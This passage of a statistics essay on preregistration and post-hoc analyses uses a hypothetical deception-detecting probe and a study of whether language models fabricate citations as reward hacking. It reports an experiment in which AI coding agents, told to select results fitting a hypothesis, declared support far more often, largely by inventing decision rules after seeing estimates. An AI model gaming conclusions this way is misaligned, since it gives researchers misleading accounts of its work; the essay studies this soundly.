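| After that failure, at least one of 20 independent variants passes | at most 1 | 0.64 | at most 1.56 | at most 0.08 |
| After that failure, at least one variant passes, and the variants amount to five independent tests | at most 1 | 0.23 | at most 4.42 | at most 0.19 |
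| After the failure and the pass among 20 variants, a fresh frozen test passes | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | about 0.57 |

A pass found among 20 independent variants hardly changes the reader's mind. Even if the variants overlap so much that they amount to only five independent tests, the reader ends up slightly less confident than before the team ran any analyses.

The fresh test in the last row needs new transcripts, because the winning variant, rerun unchanged on the old ones, would certainly pass whether or not the probe worked. On new transcripts, a pass is as informative as a pass on the original test would have been. The belief reaches only 0.57, rather than 0.80, because the original failure still counts. Without the search, a fresh pass after the failed test would have raised the belief to 0.46. Almost all the improvement therefore comes from the new data, and the main use of the search is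 to suggest which variant to test on them.

The 0.08 takes into account only that at least one variant passed. The team reported all 20, so the reader also knows that 19 failed. Suppose that one unidentified variant works, with a power of 0.80, and the other 19 are useless. The probability of exactly one pass is then 0.38, the same as if all 20 were useless, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 0.05. If the hypothesis implied that most of the variants should work, a single pass would count against it.

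The size of the best result's p-value matters too. If none of the 20 worked, the chance that any of them would reach a p-value below 0.001 is about 0.02, so a result that extreme could have a likelihood ratio as high as 50. An extreme enough result can still be strong evidence after a wide search, provided the reader knows how wide the search was.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation records each test only as a pass or a fail. Readers who know the actual score should use it, because a near miss is different evidence from a clear failure. A frozen AUROC just below the 0.549 needed to pass is about 2.7 times as probable if the true value is 0.575 as if it is 0.5. Seeing that score would raise a reader's probability that the true value is 0.575 from 0.20 to about 0.40, though the team would still have to report a failure under its rule. If a near-copy of the test then passed with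 a p-value of 0.049, the reader would learn almost nothing new.

Another assumption is that, given the hypothesis, the later tests are independent of the failed one. This is doubtful when they all use the same transcripts. If the frozen test failed partly because those transcripts happened to make deception look like honesty, the variants would be affected too. They would then pass less often than the formula suggests, whether or not the probe works. A lower pass rate for useless probes makes a pass more informative, but a lower pass rate for working probes makes it less informative.

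Either effect can be larger. Suppose the errors of all 21 analyses correlate at 0.8, and a working probe would work equally well in each. The likelihood ratio for at least one later pass is then about 5.5, which raises the reader's probability from 0.05 to about 0.22, roughly back to the starting point. The ceilings of 1.56 and 4.42 therefore do not apply to every search. Authors who want readers to give a later pass more credit can publish every score, so that readers can see how the analyses correlate.

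The calculation also assumes the hypothesis stays the same. If the winning variant reads another layer, the team might now claim only that a probe on that layer detects deception. The original failure counts less against this narrower claim, perhaps hardly at all. But the new claim needs its own starting probability, and the team chose that layer because its variant won. Suppose a generous reader ignores the failure and gives the new claim the original starting probability of 0.20. A pass from a search of 20 independent variants raises this to at most 0.28.

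### Evidence and the risk it ran

These calculations require knowing roughly how many variants the team tried, and readers of most papers don't know this. Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023), in *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, base their account of preregistration on this uncertainty. They argue that evidence is more persuasive when the study had a higher theoretical risk, which they define as the probability that it would fail to find supporting evidence if the hypothesis were false. This equals 1 minus the false-positive rate of the whole procedure. In one of their examples, an experimenter shows students the solution to a puzzle and then counts their success as proof that the puzzle takes insight. The students could copy the answer, so the prediction had almost no chance of failing even if the puzzle took no insight.

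The statistical test puts an upper limit on theoretical risk. With a threshold of 0.01, the risk is at most 0.99, and it is lower if the authors tried other exclusions, outcomes or ways of filling in missing data. The authors may know how much lower, but a reader has to average over the possibilities, and this average is much less favourable to the hypothesis than the best case.

Peikert and colleagues calculate the difference for a hypothesis with a starting probability of 0.10 and a study with a power of 0.80. If the reader knows that the false-positive rate was 0.01, a positive result raises the probability to 90%. If the reader knows only that the rate was between 0.01 and 1, and treats every value as equally likely, the same result raises it to 22%. For the invented study, their formula gives 0.80 for a frozen pass that the reader can verify and 0.33 for an identical pass in a paper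 with no record of how the team chose its analysis.

The second figure assumes a very sceptical reader. Treating every rate up to 1 as equally likely means assuming that, on average, studies of a false hypothesis report support for it more than half the time. A reader who suspected a search equivalent to about five independent tests could go as high as 0.52. The gap between readers who know the risk and readers who don't is real, but its size depends on how much searching the doubtful readers suspect.

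On this account, the main purpose of preregistration is to let readers judge how much risk a study ran, not to make that risk as high as possible, so it helps exploratory studies too. Peikert and colleagues give the example of a procedure with a false-positive rate of 0.20, which is high by the usual standards. With the same starting probability and power, a positive result raises the reader's belief to 0.31 if the reader knows the rate, but only to 0.15 if it could be anything from 0.20 upwards. Researchers who plan to explore can write the whole search as code, run it on simulated data with no effect, and report how often it still finds one.

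The account also explains why a deviation from the plan can be justified and still weaken the evidence. If a plan doesn't specify how to handle missing values and some turn up, the researchers must either choose a method afterwards or report nothing. Peikert and colleagues think they should choose one, although readers will then be less sure of the risk. The researchers can limit this uncertainty by using an obvious default or by showing the results of every reasonable option.

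Peikert and colleagues argue that if researchers meant to try K analyses in turn and the first one succeeded, the relevant false-positive rate is still that of the whole intended series. Other philosophers and statisticians reply that neither intentions nor the time of choosing can change what the data show. Peikert and colleagues concede that their own answer may depend on exactly what the hypothesis claims.

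### When variants cost almost nothing

Stefan and Schönbrodt chose their simulation settings assuming that researchers do not automate p-hacking and know only a few ways to analyse their data. AI coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and run code on their own, make both assumptions harder to defend. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 teams of human researchers had studied this question with the same data. Each agent carried out the task 20 times, from the research plan to the written conclusion.

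Claude Code produced about 53 statistical models per run, compared with about 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. It exceeded its plan in every run, producing 2.6 times as many models as its plans implied, while the human teams produced 1.8 times as many as theirs implied. Many of Claude Code's models were closely related, so they do not amount to 53 independent tests. But a human team would have needed much longer to write them.

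Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, but its estimates hardly changed. The average share of statistical models in a run with a significant result in the predicted direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change within the margin of error. Codex declared support in only five of 20 runs, up from three.

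Under the new instruction, Claude Code mostly changed how it drew conclusions from its estimates. Twelve of its 20 plans had no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those 12 runs declared support. In another run, it introduced a rule after seeing that 16 of 18 main estimates were in the expected direction, and concluded that this was enough support. A reader who checked only the estimates would have missed the change, so there is a practical reason to set the decision rule in advance along with the analysis.

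The instruction in that experiment was blunt, and most researchers would not write it. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, report that subtler wording can also nudge agents towards searching for confirmation. Neither result shows how many variants researchers leave out of their papers when they use agents. The agents' runs left plans, code and conclusions that the experimenters could read and count. If researchers publish the same files, readers can estimate how many models the agent tried, which even the researchers may not know if they keep only the best one.

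## Does the time of choosing matter in itself?

Statisticians disagree about whether the number of analyses behind a result should change what the result means. Suppose two teams have the same transcripts and the same scores for probes on 20 layers of a model. One team named layer 12 in advance, and the other picked it after seeing that it scored best. Some statisticians hold that both teams have the same evidence that a probe on layer 12 detects deception, and others think the second team has much less. Timing may also be only a clue to something else, such as how closely a team fitted its claim to the data, which a reader can sometimes check directly.

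### The likelihood principle

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence that data provide about competing hypotheses is in the likelihoods of those hypotheses. If two sets of data give likelihoods that differ only by a constant factor, they provide the same evidence, because the factor cancels when we compare hypotheses.

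An opinion poll shows how this conflicts with p-values. A pollster asks 50 voters, and 19 support the liberal candidate. If she had planned to ask exactly 50 people, the probability of 19 or fewer supporters in an evenly split electorate would be 0.059. If she had planned to stop at the 19th supporter, the probability of needing 50 or more people would be 0.043. The same answers are therefore significant at the 0.05 threshold only under the second plan. The likelihood under the second plan is 0.38 times the likelihood under the first, whatever the true level of support, so under either plan the answers are 4.1 times as probable if support is 40% as if it is 50%.

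Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who set out this reasoning for psychologists in 1963, accepted that it allows researchers to collect data until they have proved their point or run out of money or patience, and that their reason for stopping has no bearing on what the data mean. In 1977 the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz applied the principle to hypotheses and concluded that it makes no difference whether a researcher thought of a hypothesis before seeing the data or because of them.

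In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle mathematically from two premises that look harmless. One is that a summary containing all the relevant information in the data is as good as the data, and the other is that experiments nobody performed are irrelevant. By 1970 he had given up the principle because it offers no control over how often researchers are misled. In *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, Gandenberger gives a proof that avoids two standard replies to Birnbaum's, but he urges caution about using such proofs against frequentist methods, which judge a procedure by how often it errs.

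One of the most awkward examples for the principle comes from the statistician Richard Royall, who supports it. Mayo (2018) uses the example in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* to argue against judging evidence by likelihoods alone. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. That card is 52 times as probable from a deck made up entirely of aces of diamonds as from a normal deck. Every card has a matching trick deck, so anyone who picks the trick deck after seeing the card will always find a likelihood ratio of 52 against a normal deck. If the deck is normal, someone who names the ace of diamonds beforehand will get that ratio only once in 52 draws on average.

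Royall replies that evidence is different from belief. The card favours the trick deck, but few people will believe the deck is a trick one, because that was so improbable to begin with. Suppose a player thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the deck is some kind of trick deck, and that all 52 kinds are equally likely. The ace multiplies the odds on one kind by 52 and rules out the other 51, so the probability of a trick deck stays at exactly one in 1,000.

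Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks this reply leaves too much to prior beliefs. Researchers often find their own after-the-fact explanations convincing, so they have trouble assigning them low probabilities. She also argues that although the hypothesis may be quite believable, the test was poor because it had little chance of exposing an error. Even if two people gave the same hypothesis the same prior probability, she would want to distinguish the one who fixed it in advance from the one who found it by searching. A Bayesian can answer that the two cases no longer differ once all 20 scores are available.

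### What a selective report leaves out

That answer depends on having all 20 scores, and readers often don't. Suppose a paper reports one probe with an AUROC of 0.57 and a standard error of 0.03. That score is 15 times as probable with a true AUROC of 0.575 as with one of 0.5. But if it was the highest score among 20 independent variants and the paper omits the other 19, the reader has learned only that the best of 20 scores was 0.57. That result is about 1.2 times as probable when one unidentified variant has a true AUROC of 0.575 and the rest have 0.5 as when all 20 have 0.5.

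The second calculation is as consistent with the likelihood principle as the first. A reader who arrives at 15 has used the likelihoods for the wrong data. So when the report is incomplete, even someone who thinks the time of choosing is irrelevant needs to know about the search. With all 20 scores, they could do the calculation without knowing which variant the team ran first or what it hoped to find.

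Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who favours Bayesian statistics and also promotes preregistration, makes a similar point in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*. He imagines a robot that has assigned a prior probability to every hypothesis it could entertain and then sees unbiased data. The robot would need neither preregistration nor a correction for multiple tests. People can't assign all those probabilities, and hindsight makes whatever fits the data seem more plausible. They also receive other researchers' data after conditions, participants or whole studies have been left out. Wagenmakers calls updating on such selected data hopeless.

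The likelihood principle also assumes a statistical model that everyone accepts. In the discussion of Birnbaum's proof, Irwin Bross objected that it is always an open question whether the model is adequate, and that this is often what a study is meant to test. Researchers run many sensitivity analyses because somebody doubts the model. If the Drug X statisticians fill in missing blood-pressure readings in a different way, they cannot use the likelihood principle to decide which way is right.

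### Severity

Mayo's alternative is to ask how severe a test was. A claim has passed a severe test if the test would probably have shown it to be false, had it been false. In a properly designed significance test, the severity for the claim that an effect exists is 1 minus the p-value. Severity is similar to the theoretical risk that Peikert and colleagues use.

The same result can test some claims severely and others poorly. In another of Royall's examples, an old treatment succeeds in about 20% of patients, and a new one succeeds in nine patients out of 17. If the new treatment were no better, nine or more successes would be very improbable (p = 0.003), so the claim that it beats the old one has passed a severe test. The claim that it succeeds in 80% of patients has not passed one, because a treatment that good would almost always have produced more than nine successes.

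Searching reduces severity when it makes a positive result likely even if there is nothing to find. When there is no effect, a researcher who tests after every new observation and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a 32% chance of getting a significant result within 50 observations. The chance is 53% within 1,000 observations, and a significant result is certain if the researcher never gives up. Edwards and colleagues knew this, and Savage concluded that the fault lay with significance levels, because they depend on when the researcher meant to stop.

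Savage also had a partial defence. If a researcher compares two exact hypotheses, both fixed in advance, the probability that the data will favour the false one by a factor of 20 at any point is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher continues. For a factor of r, the limit is 1/r. This limit fails if the researcher can choose the rival hypothesis after seeing the data, as the trick deck shows. So fixing the hypothesis in advance helps protect even people who measure evidence by likelihoods from error.

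### Searches that do no harm

In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, Mayo argues that selection after seeing the data matters only when it lowers severity. One of her examples of a harmless search is a DNA database. Police compare DNA from a crime scene with every profile in the database and find one match. The match is both their reason for suspecting that person and evidence against him, but the evidence can still be very strong because a false match is so improbable.

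The strength of the evidence from a match depends on the number of profiles searched and the chance of a false match for each one. Suppose the database holds a million profiles and the culprit's is not among them. If each profile has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about one in a million. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one is 63%, and a match means little without other evidence. The same formula applies to the probe variants. A search through 20 variants is much smaller, but each variant has a 5% chance of passing by luck.

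Another of her examples is the eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the sun to measure how far its gravity bends their light. One set of plates from Brazil was blurred and indicated about half the bending that Einstein had predicted. The astronomers blamed the sun's heat for distorting the mirror and gave those plates little weight. They had used the same plates to arrive at this explanation and to test it, and the decision favoured Einstein. Mayo still counts the explanation as well tested. Her criterion is whether the plates would have looked different if the mirror had been sound. This case is harder than the database because nobody can calculate the probability of error, and a sceptic could reasonably ask how closely the astronomers would have examined the mirror if the plates had agreed with Einstein.

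The psychologist Daniël Lakens and his colleagues use severity to justify preregistration. They argue that a plan written without access to the data lets other scientists see which later decisions could have made a test easier to pass. On this account, the date of an analysis has no evidential value of its own, and a late analysis can be as good as an early one if readers can see in some other way that it could easily have failed.

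A longstanding objection to severity is that it makes evidence depend on intentions that only the researchers know. Mayo and the statistician David Cox discuss researchers who planned to relate y to x, but switched to the logarithms of both. Mayo and Cox would correct for the choice if the researchers switched because the logarithms gave a smaller p-value, but not if they switched because the logarithms gave a straighter line, which makes the statistical model more accurate. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, asks what happens if the logarithms did both. The severity then depends on why the researchers switched, which no one can determine from the data.

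Mayo replies that researchers' intentions shape every test, but that this doesn't make those intentions private, since records can reveal them. The uncertainty in this example is also limited, because choosing the better of two tests can at most double the false-positive rate. The objection is stronger when nobody knows how many alternatives the researchers considered.

### Prediction and accommodation

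Philosophers argued about whether timing matters long before researchers preregistered their studies. A theory predicts a result if its author derived the result without using it to build the theory, and accommodates a result if its author built the theory to fit it. Predictivism is the view that a successful prediction supports a theory more than an accommodated result does. As Wagenmakers recounts, John Stuart Mill thought predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called their benefits "altogether imaginary". The philosopher C. S. Peirce and the psychologist Adriaan de Groot supported predictivism.

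Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober defend a moderate form of predictivism. They argue that prediction matters as a sign that a theory was not overfitted, or tailored to chance features of one set of data. Probes are prone to overfitting. A probe with 4,000 adjustable weights can almost always separate 200 transcripts perfectly into any two groups, even if the labels are random. Its score on those transcripts is therefore not evidence that it detects deception, but a good score on transcripts it was not trained on is, because the weights could not have adapted to them.

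If the concern is overfitting, the date an analysis was chosen is useful only when readers can't check for overfitting another way. Bayesians can check by averaging the likelihood over every curve in a family, an approach that Wagenmakers quotes from Rosenkrantz in *Rosenkrantz on Severity and the Problem of Old Evidence*. If the quadratic family and the family of straight lines fit equally well, the straight lines have the higher average, so the quadratic family is favored only if it fits sufficiently better. Wagenmakers takes this as support for his view that Bayesian statistics can accommodate severe testing. But averaging penalizes flexibility only in the models that researchers report, so it can't account for models they tried and left out.

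Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, suggest checking more directly whether the result appears among the reasons given for the hypothesis. If it does, it cannot also support the hypothesis, because the argument would be circular. If the researchers deduced the hypothesis from existing theory and other evidence, the result can support it, even if seeing the result prompted the deduction. Readers can check this from the paper's argument without knowing when anyone thought of the hypothesis. Wagenmakers agrees that a theory can gain support from old data that its author did not use to develop it.

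This check detects circular arguments, but it misses another kind of selection. Suppose researchers find that women score higher than men on some measure, then search the literature and find an old theory that implies this. The theory does not depend on the new result. But if the literature also contains a theory that implies the reverse, the researchers could have found a matching theory whichever way the result went. Rubin and Donkin accept that researchers can produce a later "prediction" of any result. They respond that readers should compare the explanation with its rivals and prefer theories that are simple and plausible and that rule out more possible results. This works when there are developed theories to compare, but in the probe study, the team may have no theory of why layer 12 should work better than layer 13.

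### When the unplanned test is better

Rubin and Donkin go further and argue that an unplanned test can be more convincing than a planned one. They imagine a researcher who registers a comparison of men's and women's self-esteem, using a scale with five questions. A planned check shows that the answers to the five questions are not consistent with one another. The researcher traces the problem to the fourth question, probably because of an error in its wording, and finds that the scale is reliable without it. The planned test with five questions and the unplanned test with four give contradictory results, and Rubin and Donkin would rely more on the unplanned test.

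They are right about this example. The researcher dropped the question because it did not fit with the other four, and that reason does not depend on which sex scored higher. A severe tester could agree, provided the researcher would have dropped the question however it affected the comparison. The researcher should still report both results, because a reader may doubt that this condition was met.

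Their other arguments rest on less evidence. They suggest that publicly committing to a plan makes researchers reluctant to abandon it, but acknowledge that the supporting research studied people in general, not scientists. They also worry that readers may credit a theory for a researcher's lucky guess, and say that nobody has measured how often this happens. They claim only that some exploratory tests can be more compelling than some confirmatory ones, not that exploratory tests usually are.

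A better argument is that unplanned analyses can correct a planned conclusion. In a study of whether awe increases interest in science, the preregistered analyses were consistent with the author's theory. Exploratory analyses then raised the possibility that awe had its effects simply because it is a positive emotion, an alternative that a researcher who stuck to the plan would have missed.

### Is the registered path arbitrary?

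Some critics question whether the registered analysis deserves any special status. In the Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path*, Oberauer describes a study in which 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and reached different conclusions. Oberauer imagines that the organisers had picked some teams at random and told them to preregister. If preregistered results count for more, the answer about racial bias could depend on which teams the organisers picked.

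He thinks the same problem arises when one team chooses among 29 equally good analyses and registers one of them. If a reviewer then asks for another of the 29 and it gives a different answer, he sees no reason to prefer the registered one. He concludes that the data can't answer the question in that case, and that preregistration was unnecessary if all the reasonable analyses agree. He therefore recommends running all of them, or a representative sample, and publishing the raw data so that sceptics can run their own.

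Oberauer's argument works when readers can see the alternatives. If they can see only one analysis, an arbitrary choice is better than a motivated one. Suppose three of the 29 analyses support the authors' hypothesis. Authors who choose blindly will pick one of those three about 10% of the time, but authors who look at the results first can always pick one. The authors did not choose the registered analysis for its result, although it is no more correct than the other 28.

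Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Preregistration is Redundant, at Best* that a plan cannot make up for a weak theory, since even a random guess can be registered and may come true. In their view, a strong theory determines which comparisons to make, and scientists can take a later explanation seriously if they test it as rigorously as an earlier one. Wagenmakers agrees that preregistration does little for theory, and calls it "a crutch for a crutch". He replies that its purpose is to stop researchers from biasing their results, often without realising it. Astrophysicists have stronger theories than psychologists do, yet they commonly hide the outcome from the people analysing the data. He also challenges the critics to name one theory in psychology that leaves no choice about how to test it. The critics' point about weak theory still matters, because an endpoint fixed in advance can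 provide good evidence for a claim that was not worth testing.

### Plans that allow changes

Rubin's 2025 paper raises an objection that applies even if one accepts severity. Suppose a team plans to use Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups have equal variances, but will switch to Welch's version if the data violate that assumption. Other samples might have other problems that require other changes. A reader would need to know how the team would have handled all of these problems to know the procedure's false-positive rate. Nobody knows this, so Rubin concludes that a plan open to such changes makes severity no clearer than having no plan. But if the team forbids changes, it will sometimes run an invalid test.

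Lakens proposes that other scientists can judge a change by checking which analyses were defensible and what results they would have given. Rubin answers that this covers only the sample the team drew, not other samples that might have prompted different changes.

The false-positive rate after a post-hoc choice is unknown, but readers can judge it better in some cases than in others. Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations suggest that switching between standard tests of the same difference adds little to the rate. A team that fixed its outcome and exclusions and changed only the test had far fewer analyses to choose from than a team with no plan. Researchers can also write foreseeable changes into the plan or use Welch's test from the start.

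Rubin prefers a different account of error rates, based on Karl Popper's work. Popper measured the severity of a test by how much more probable the result is under the hypothesis and background knowledge together than under background knowledge alone. This measure does not depend on how the researcher chose the result or the hypothesis. On this view, an error rate applies to the specific claim a researcher makes. If a paper makes a claim about layer 12 and tests it once at the 0.05 threshold, the error rate for that claim is 5%, whatever happened with the other 19 layers. If it makes a joint claim based on three tests, the rate is 14%.

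Rubin's 5% is the correct probability that layer 12 would pass if it were useless. But a reader who is told only about the best of the 20 layers needs the probability that at least one would pass, which is 64% if they are all useless and independent. The reader could use the 5% if the team had fixed layer 12 as its endpoint and would have reported it whatever its score.

### An endpoint with half its history missing

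Suppose a paper reports that its frozen endpoint failed and one chosen later succeeded, without saying what else the authors tried. Someone who accepts the likelihood principle cannot calculate the likelihoods, because the paper shows only a selection from the data. Mayo would treat the severity as low, since nobody can work it out. On Hitchcock and Sober's view, readers lose the reassurance a prediction gives against overfitting and must check for it some other way. Oberauer would want the raw data and the results of other reasonable analyses.

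Rubin is the exception, arguing that the authors can claim a result on the later endpoint at its ordinary error rate as long as they make no wider claim. Even so, he and Donkin encourage researchers to share their data and materials and publish robustness analyses, because they think exposing biases is more realistic than eliminating them.

So people who disagree about timing would still ask the authors for much the same things: the data, the results of the other analyses, and the reason for choosing this endpoint. Once the authors provided them, a Bayesian would weigh all the results together regardless of which analysis came first, whereas Mayo would still say that the search weakens the evidence from the selected result. If only one of 20 independent variants passed, and narrowly, both would regard that pass as weak evidence.

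## Which post-hoc analyses deserve more weight

Whatever readers think about timing in principle, they need a way to tell a useful late analysis from a convenient one. Five questions help:

1. Does the analysis keep the same estimand?
2. Did something independent of the result, such as a bug, force it?
3. How many alternatives were open to the authors, and do they show them all?
4. Could the analysis have failed, given that it reuses the same data?
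5. Does it push towards what the authors hoped to find, or against it?

The examples for all five come from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), because its author recorded each change, and the evidence available at the time, in unusual detail. Naboulsi investigated whether language models invent references because their training rewards answers that look well sourced. The study put a fixed set of 900 questions to three models, each at four stages of training, from a base model that only continues text to a finished assistant. Some questions called for well-known works, some for real but obscure ones, and some had no correct citation.

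Naboulsi predicted that the later stages of training (post-training) would raise fabrication most steeply for obscure works. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% of answers about obscure works, but this rise was not significantly steeper than for well-known works, so the registered test failed. A second prediction succeeded, because asking for citations raised fabrication much more in post-trained models than in base models.

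### Does it keep the same estimand?

One of the planned sensitivity analyses adjusted the second result for the number of citations in each answer. In a later version of the study with 15 models, this cut the odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean that the request affected both kinds of model equally. Asking for citations makes post-trained models cite more, and an answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations was fake. The extra citations are therefore part of how the request has its effect, and adjusting for them removes that part.

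Naboulsi points out that the adjusted figure addresses a different question because it concerns answers with the same number of citations. When authors add an adjustment like this after seeing their results, readers should judge the adjusted result as a new claim.

### Did something independent of the result force it?

The citation study first used software to look up each reference in databases. A language model with web search then re-examined any reference that the software had labelled fake or unverifiable. The plan was to trust the software's "real" labels, and to record an amendment if more than 8% of them proved wrong. In a blind hand-check, 8 of 20 (40%) were wrong. Naboulsi then had the model re-examine 6,852 of the references labelled "real" before running the confirmatory analysis.

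The reason for this correction was the error rate in the labels, which a reader can assess without knowing whether the hypothesis succeeded. Asking for citations produced more fabrication than asking for a longer answer, and the correction widened the gap in the hypothesis's favor, from 12.6 percentage points to 28.4. Naboulsi reported both figures, and both support the same conclusion, so readers can accept the finding without trusting the correction.

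Finding a real fault is less reassuring if the authors looked for one only because the result disappointed them. A team that audits its code only after failures will fix bugs that hid real effects but miss bugs that created false ones.

### How many alternatives were open, and do the authors show them all?

Naboulsi also trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, then tested whether it could separate real citations from fake ones. It could not (AUROC 0.434). The choice of layer doesn't explain the failure, since the paper reports the AUROC for all 33 layers and none exceeds 0.528. Because every layer is reported, it hardly matters whether this check was planned in advance.

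Alternative analyses are often harder to notice than a different choice of layer. In pilot data, the gap between the two prompts was about −2 points by one reasonable calculation and −7 by another. Naboulsi was drafting a rule that would count any gap at or below −5 as a loss, so the method of calculation could have decided the verdict. The final rule specified one method. If it hadn't, a reader of the paper would probably never have suspected there was a choice.

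### Could it have failed?

Under the first draft of that rule, no result could have counted against the thesis. The original plan did not cover a negative gap, which would mean that asking for a longer answer caused more fabrication than asking for citations. When the pilot suggested a negative gap, Naboulsi drafted an amendment that treated a positive gap as support for the thesis, no gap as leaving it open, and a negative gap as evidence of a broader kind of reward hacking. Reviewers rejected this draft over two rounds, and the final version counted a clearly negative gap against the claim that asking for citations was responsible for the fabrication.

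A test that could have failed can still be too easy to pass. A second probe, trained directly on citations, separated real ones from fake ones with an AUROC of 0.886. To check that it was not just detecting hard questions, Naboulsi compared it with a probe trained on question difficulty, which scored 0.522. Naboulsi wrote the code for this comparison after learning the 0.886, and estimated difficulty from only four answers per question. A probe trained on such a crude measure is easy to beat, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the citation probe detects more than difficulty. The paper discloses both the timing and the crudeness of the measure.

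### Does it push towards or against what the authors hoped?

The study also included a simple automatic grader that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It preferred the finished assistant's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When a post-hoc analysis kept only the pairs with equal numbers of citations, that figure fell to 51.6%. Naboulsi concluded that the grader was rewarding the number of citations, and he dropped the stronger claim that realistic-looking references fool a careless grader.

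Authors have little reason to search for an analysis that weakens their own paper, so readers can worry less about unreported alternatives. But such an analysis can still be a poor test. Of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. Counting each tie as half a win meant that the overall preference for the assistant's answer had to fall between 47% and 53%, however the grader judged the other 48 pairs. It chose the assistant's answer in 38 of those, or 79%. The data don't show that format and plausibility stop mattering when the number of citations is equal.

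Readers also need to consider what result the authors wanted, which may not be a positive one. A company checking whether Drug X damages the liver would like to find no damage, so a post-hoc analysis that removes a sign of harm needs as much scrutiny as one that produces a benefit.

### When departing from the plan improves the test

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Lakens (2024) describes five situations in which researchers might deviate. He argues that deviations can lower or raise the severity of a test, and can also make its conclusions more valid. Validity here means that the test measures what the researchers claim it measures and that its assumptions hold.

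| Situation | Example | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The planned method for confidence intervals would have taken Naboulsi about 19,200 worker-hours of computing, so the paper uses a standard approximation | Little effect on severity, because no registered decision relied on the planned intervals |
| Error in the plan | Naboulsi's list of models included one base model twice, which would have duplicated 3,600 answers | Counting it once raises validity and severity |
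| Missing information | The invented probe study has no rule for answers that break off halfway | Dropping them can raise validity but lower severity |
| Violation of an untested assumption | The probe team's test treats answers as independent, but several come from each conversation | A test that allows for this raises validity and severity |
| False auxiliary hypothesis (a background assumption the test relies on) | The citation software's "real" labels were often wrong | Correcting them raises validity, while the effect on severity depends on how the author chose the correction |

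Suppose a tenth of the probe team's answers break off halfway. Dropping them makes the AUROC a better measure of whether the probe detects deception in complete answers. If the team chooses between the two scores after seeing both, a useless probe gets two chances to pass. But because the two versions share 90% of their data, the false-positive rate rises only from 5% to about 6%. Most readers would accept that loss of severity for a more meaningful measurement.

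Suppose the 200 answers came from 50 conversations, each entirely honest or entirely deceptive, and that scores within a conversation correlate at 0.5. The planned test treats the answers as independent, so it would pass a useless probe about 15% of the time. A test that accounts for the correlation brings this back to 5%. Switching to that test departs from the team's plan, but it makes the analysis both more valid and more severe.

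### Checking a success and rescuing a failure

The same post-hoc analysis can deserve quite different weight depending on whether the preregistered test passed. After a pass, authors use it to check the result. If the result holds, they have ruled out one rival explanation, such as incomplete answers.

A successful check is much weaker evidence than a replication because it shares the noise in the original sample. Suppose a useless probe passes the frozen test by luck, and the team repeats the test without a random tenth of the transcripts. The probe will pass again about 74% of the time, compared with only 5% on fresh transcripts. A failed check is often more informative, since a real effect should usually survive a small change.

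After a preregistered test fails, researchers may try to replace the negative result with one from a post-hoc analysis. That analysis has to outweigh the recorded result, whereas a check after a positive result only has to remove a doubt. The researchers are also likely to have tried more analyses, because they had a reason to continue until something worked, while a team whose test passed can stop after a check or two.

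*The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, part of an online guide to data analysis, gives advice that fits this asymmetry. It encourages researchers to add unplanned analyses to a sensitivity analysis, provided they mark them as unplanned. It advises strongly against changing the primary analysis, even when a journal's referees ask for the change, because a researcher who has found a significant alternative will struggle not to switch. It allows exceptions when the data look quite unlike what the researchers expected, or when they realise their plan contained a blunder.

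A post-hoc analysis that rescues a failed result is easiest to defend when the planned test never really took place. If the probe team's software returned the same score for every transcript, the AUROC would be 0.5 however well the probe could detect deception. Rerunning the analysis with repaired software would then be the first real test of the probe.

Naboulsi's case was less clear-cut. After the main prediction failed, a comparison with the registered plan showed that the study had used only 12 of the 23 planned model versions. Its power to detect the predicted effect was 73%, not the planned 97.5%. Naboulsi then committed to collecting exactly three more of the registered versions, a number chosen to raise power above 80%, and to reporting the outcome either way. Power rose to 83%, the prediction failed again, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction.

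This was a fair way to repair a study after a disappointing result. But if the second test had passed, readers should still have discounted it, because about 80% of the answers in the new analysis came from the old one and the author looked for the shortfall only after the first test failed. The second test also failed, which strengthens the case against the prediction.

### Showing every defensible analysis

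Authors can run every reasonable analysis instead of defending one post-hoc choice. This is called multiverse analysis. A closely related version is specification-curve analysis, where a specification is one complete set of analytic choices.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, illustrate the method with simulated data on whether inflammation causes depression. They created 300 imaginary people and gave inflammation a true direct effect of 0.20 on a standardised scale. The analysis then has five steps:

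1. List the decisions and the options for each. Here there were 19 ways to measure inflammation from four blood markers, 16 combinations of other variables to adjust for, and four ways to treat extreme values.
2. Cross the options. This gives 19 × 16 × 4, or 1,216 specifications.
3. Run every specification.
4. Show the spread. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with a panel underneath that shows which choices produced each one.
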